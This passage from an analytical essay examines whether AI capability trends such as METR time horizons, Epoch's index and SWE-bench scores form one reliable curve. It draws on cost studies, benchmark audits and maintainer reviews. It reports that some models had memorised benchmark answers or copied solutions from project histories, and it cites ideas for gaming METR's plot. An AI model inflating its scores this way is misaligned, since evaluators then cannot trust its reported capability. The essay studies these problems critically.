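The first row happens to come close to METR's long-run figure of about seven months, which is no reason to prefer it.

METR's own series avoids this problem by using working time throughout, but working time may not measure the same thing in every task. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised this with Rein by comparing multiplying 67 by 34 with solving a simple differential equation. Someone who knows how to do both might need a couple of minutes for either, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models can solve olympiad mathematics but still fail at slightly complicated errands, and he hopes task length captures something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called this an open question.

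Time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task, as chess shows. In a calculation reported by Epoch AI, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu converted chess ratings into time horizons. He estimated that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and that modern ones would have horizons of decades. The conversion is speculative, but programs that could beat most people at chess still couldn't write a letter, even though some researchers had considered chess a good proxy for general intelligence.

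### Do the points come from the same kind of system?

A curve that joins a translation engine, a collection of scripts and small models, and a general model inside a harness is misleading because it treats different kinds of system as one. The harness can change even within one benchmark. Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so a rise in scores across that date may not come entirely from better models.

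Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time. Each year, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10, while the cost of running the model with the best score rose by a factor of 3 to 18.

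Record-setting runs can become more expensive even as the price per token falls. If the price falls to a tenth but the next small improvement takes 100 times as many tokens, a record-setting run costs ten times as much as before.

Costs can't rise this fast for long. At these rates, a run that costs $100 today would cost between about $24,000 and $189 million in five years. The curve may continue if costs stop rising, but better methods would have to replace whatever the extra spending now contributes.

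Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure that contribution by estimating how fast scores rose with and without an adjustment for the cost of the run. They looked at models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) grew about 3.7-fold a year without the adjustment and 2-fold with it. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the faster rate and 66% at the slower one.

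About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was therefore associated with higher spending. The share was much smaller on contest mathematics and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, though the software estimate rests on only 13 data points. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, may have improved results on those two tests without directly raising the cost of a run.

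The result depends on the choice of models. For the seven that set records on GPQA Diamond, scores rose at the same rate with and without the adjustment. Seven is a small sample, but this means the evidence for a spending effect is more about what a buyer gets for a fixed budget than about record scores. That evidence is also only a correlation, since expensive models tend to differ from cheap ones in other ways.

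A defender of the single curve can fairly say that an expensive success is still a success and soon gets cheaper. In that case, the curve shows what the best-funded user can do. Someone with a fixed budget may see slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues found this on GPQA Diamond, where the best scores available below a given price levelled off.

### Does a pass mean that the work was done?

OpenAI helped make SWE-bench Verified the standard test of AI programming. In 2024 it had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

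The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

Most of these had tests that required details missing from the problem description. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix fails if its function has any other name. In another, the tests check fixes for three bugs, although the description covers only one.

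Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A programmer who solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, only slightly above the best model at the time.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had a parameter called `edit_only`, which the hidden tests required but which wasn't in the problem description. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, over as many as 15 turns per problem. Each reproduced parts of original fixes or problem descriptions, so all three had been trained on at least some of the material.

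Bad tests lower scores, but contamination raises them, especially for newer models trained after the answers had spread. A model that has memorized the required function name can pass a test that an equally skilled programmer would fail. Memorization probably accounts for part of the late rise, though OpenAI's examples don't show how many points it added.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder set with 731 public tasks. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported another audit and withdrew the recommendation. In that audit, investigator agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 34.1% broken.

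These figures are hard to reconcile with the best model's score of 80.3%. Even if it passed every sound task, 8 to 14 points must have come from tasks the reviewers considered broken. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, which inflates scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

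A sound test can still miss things that matter to the people who use the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower on average than they did under automatic grading. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

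Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of these faults, so the result doesn't show a fixed limit on what the models can do.

Whether the gap is growing matters more for the single curve than how large it is. If maintainers always accepted half of the passing patches, the curve would be lower but no less steep on a logarithmic scale. METR found that the automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' score rose faster. Although the review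 is strong evidence that passing scores overstate usable work, it is weak evidence that they overstate the pace of improvement.

### Did anyone choose the tests because they show growth?

The choice of tests can affect the trend even when people choose honestly. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the AI safety organisation CAIS, describes the usual pattern. As models approached the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified, developers moved to the harder SWE-Bench Pro, and CAIS did the same on its public dashboard.

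Keeping a saturated test in an average makes progress look too slow. Dropping it corrects that, but can make progress seem to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose scores on one test rise by 2 points a year because they are near the maximum, and scores on another rise by 40. The average gain is 21 points. If everyone stops reporting the first test, the average jumps to 40, even though the models are improving no faster.

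New tests have a different bias, because designers often keep only the questions that current models fail. For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. If the designer runs it once and keeps the roughly 500 questions it got wrong, its score on the new test is 0%. If the same model takes the test again, it will score about 50% without having improved.

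Real failures are less random than this, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction. A new test can therefore lead sceptics to underestimate how capable models are and enthusiasts to overestimate how fast they are improving.

Which subjects the tasks cover matters even more. On AXRP, Rein said METR's tasks are mostly about software because METR worries most about the risks from AI that is good at programming, cybersecurity and AI research, because developers have concentrated on these areas, and because a computer can grade the results easily. Developers' focus and easy grading also make fast progress more likely. Rein agreed that such tasks overestimate what AI can do elsewhere, though he thinks developers may be able to apply the same training methods to other fields fairly easily.

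*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published the topics of its tasks, including the 14 that took people between one and four hours. A developer could improve its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. The essay doesn't show that any developer has done this.

Replacing benchmarks affects METR's chart less than it affects a chain of percentage scores, because longer tasks extend the chart's scale instead of starting a new one. Even so, METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026 made the recent trend steeper. Outside software, anyone assembling a single curve has even more freedom to choose what to include. WMT changes its texts every year, and the Alexa Prize series that fell can be left out.

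### Will the shape persist?

Forecasts depend heavily on where the fitted line begins. METR's full series has a doubling time of 197 days, while its models since 2024 give 89. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes three ways to extend the data: a doubling every seven months, a doubling every three and a half, and a return from the faster rate to the slower one by the end of 2026. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, and treating the slowdown as a sudden switch, they give these horizons for the end of 2027:

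| Assumed doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 63 hours |
| 3.5 months until the end of 2026, then 7 months | 230 hours |
| 3.5 months | 750 hours |

In 40-hour working weeks, that is a range from about a week and a half to a little over four months.

To look for a change of pace, researchers often fit two straight lines that meet at a break point. They try every possible break date and keep the one that brings the lines closest to the data. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, since they can have the same slope, so a closer fit alone is not evidence of acceleration. A careful analyst checks whether the bent line also predicts results left out of the fit.

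The date of the break is uncertain. Epoch AI dates the break in its capability index to April 2024 and the one in METR's time horizons to October 2024, after which growth was about 40% faster. A comment on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* argues that the break in METR's data could reasonably be placed as late as mid-2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, so they can explain a break in October more easily than one in April. But there are so few record-setting models on either side of the break that a six-month difference may not mean much.

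Choosing a smooth curve is no easier. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's revised data: a plain exponential, two that grow faster than an exponential, and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well, each with an average squared error of 0.067, but the levelling curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the others all do eventually. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out older results going back to GPT-2. Adding them left the fits about equally good but produced a visible bend that no single smooth curve followed well.

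Reasoning training could have caused a single jump in the curve followed by a return to the old pace, a lasting change to a faster pace, or a continuing acceleration. These look alike at first. For example, a jump of 10 points followed by 6 points a year gives a gain of 16 points after one year, while a steady 14 points a year gives 14. After three years, the gains are 28 and 42.

The capability index now has enough data to rule out a single jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 two years later. At 6 points a year, the pace Epoch AI found for models without reasoning, the gain would have been 12 points, so a jump would have to account for the other 20.5. If the whole jump had come with the first reasoning models, o1 would have scored about 153 in December 2024 instead of 142.7, and GPT-5 would have scored about 157 the following August instead of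 150.

The gain arrived gradually, at a roughly constant rate, so there is no clear sign of continuing acceleration either. But a constant rate for two years could still be temporary. Developers may have started with very little reasoning training and increased it quickly, which they can't do forever. The best test will come when spending on this training, and on each answer, stops growing so fast. The faster pace was temporary if scores then go back to rising by about 6 points a year, and more lasting if they keep rising by 14.

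### Many measures rising together

Defenders of the single curve can reply that these faults should make the measures disagree, yet researchers find that they broadly agree. For instance, the speed-up that Epoch AI found appears in three of four measures. An error in one company's test can't explain a rise in all the others.

This is a good argument against dismissing the whole rise as an accident of measurement, but it is weaker evidence for a single underlying quantity, since the same models appear in each series. *General capability and capabilities generally* suggests that the 2024 speed-up could be an artefact shared by several measures, because people build benchmarks with current models in mind. Training aimed at automatically graded tasks could also raise scores on many such tests at once, without an equal gain in work that is harder to grade.

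That training could equally have made models better at nearly everything. Scores on more benchmarks of the same kind can't settle this, because they would rise under either explanation. Results on work that nobody can grade automatically would be more useful, but few exist so far. Some other measures don't rise together. On GAIA, for instance, accuracy improved while reliability hardly did.

### Forecasts that have come due

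The defenders' other reply is practical. Even if the curve mixes different things, a rough trend may predict better than no trend at all.

METR's original doubling time of about seven months, the best-known forecast to check, implies 2.4-fold growth in nine months. METR (2026) puts actual growth in the nine months after the study at about sixfold, so the forecast correctly predicted growth but greatly underestimated its speed.

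A longer comparison gives a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 was released a little over 11 months later. Doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of about 3 hours by then. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The trend's prediction was too low by a factor of about 4, and a prediction of no change would have been too low by a factor of about 12.

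Predictions of an early slowdown would have done badly too. An S-curve fitted to METR's data in 2025 could be steepest in the middle of that year, with each later model adding fewer minutes than the one before. Instead, the horizon grew by about 100 minutes from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 and by several hours from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

Epoch's faster trend has been a more accurate forecast, though over a shorter period of only six months. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index was rising by 15.5 points a year. That rate would take the best score from GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.1 that month to 162.9 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The slower rate from before April 2024 would give about 159, which is at the bottom of the uncertainty interval for Claude Fable 5's score.

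Both successes belong to trends within one series, however, and a single accurate forecast is weak evidence for a curve that crosses several. For example, the first two points of the deliberately bad curve, the sentence in 2019 and the chat in 2021, predict a task length of about 7.5 hours for November 2025. That looks accurate, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. It is even closer than the prediction of about two and a half hours from METR's seven-month trend. But the points were picked with the answer already known. If the first point is the 500-word article instead, the same method predicts half a minute.

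Forecasts that extend a trend from one kind of work to another have a poorer record. In Naam's comparison, the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly than the trend in METR's chart. Translated's forecast of editing times is almost due, but the company has published no recent times to check it against.
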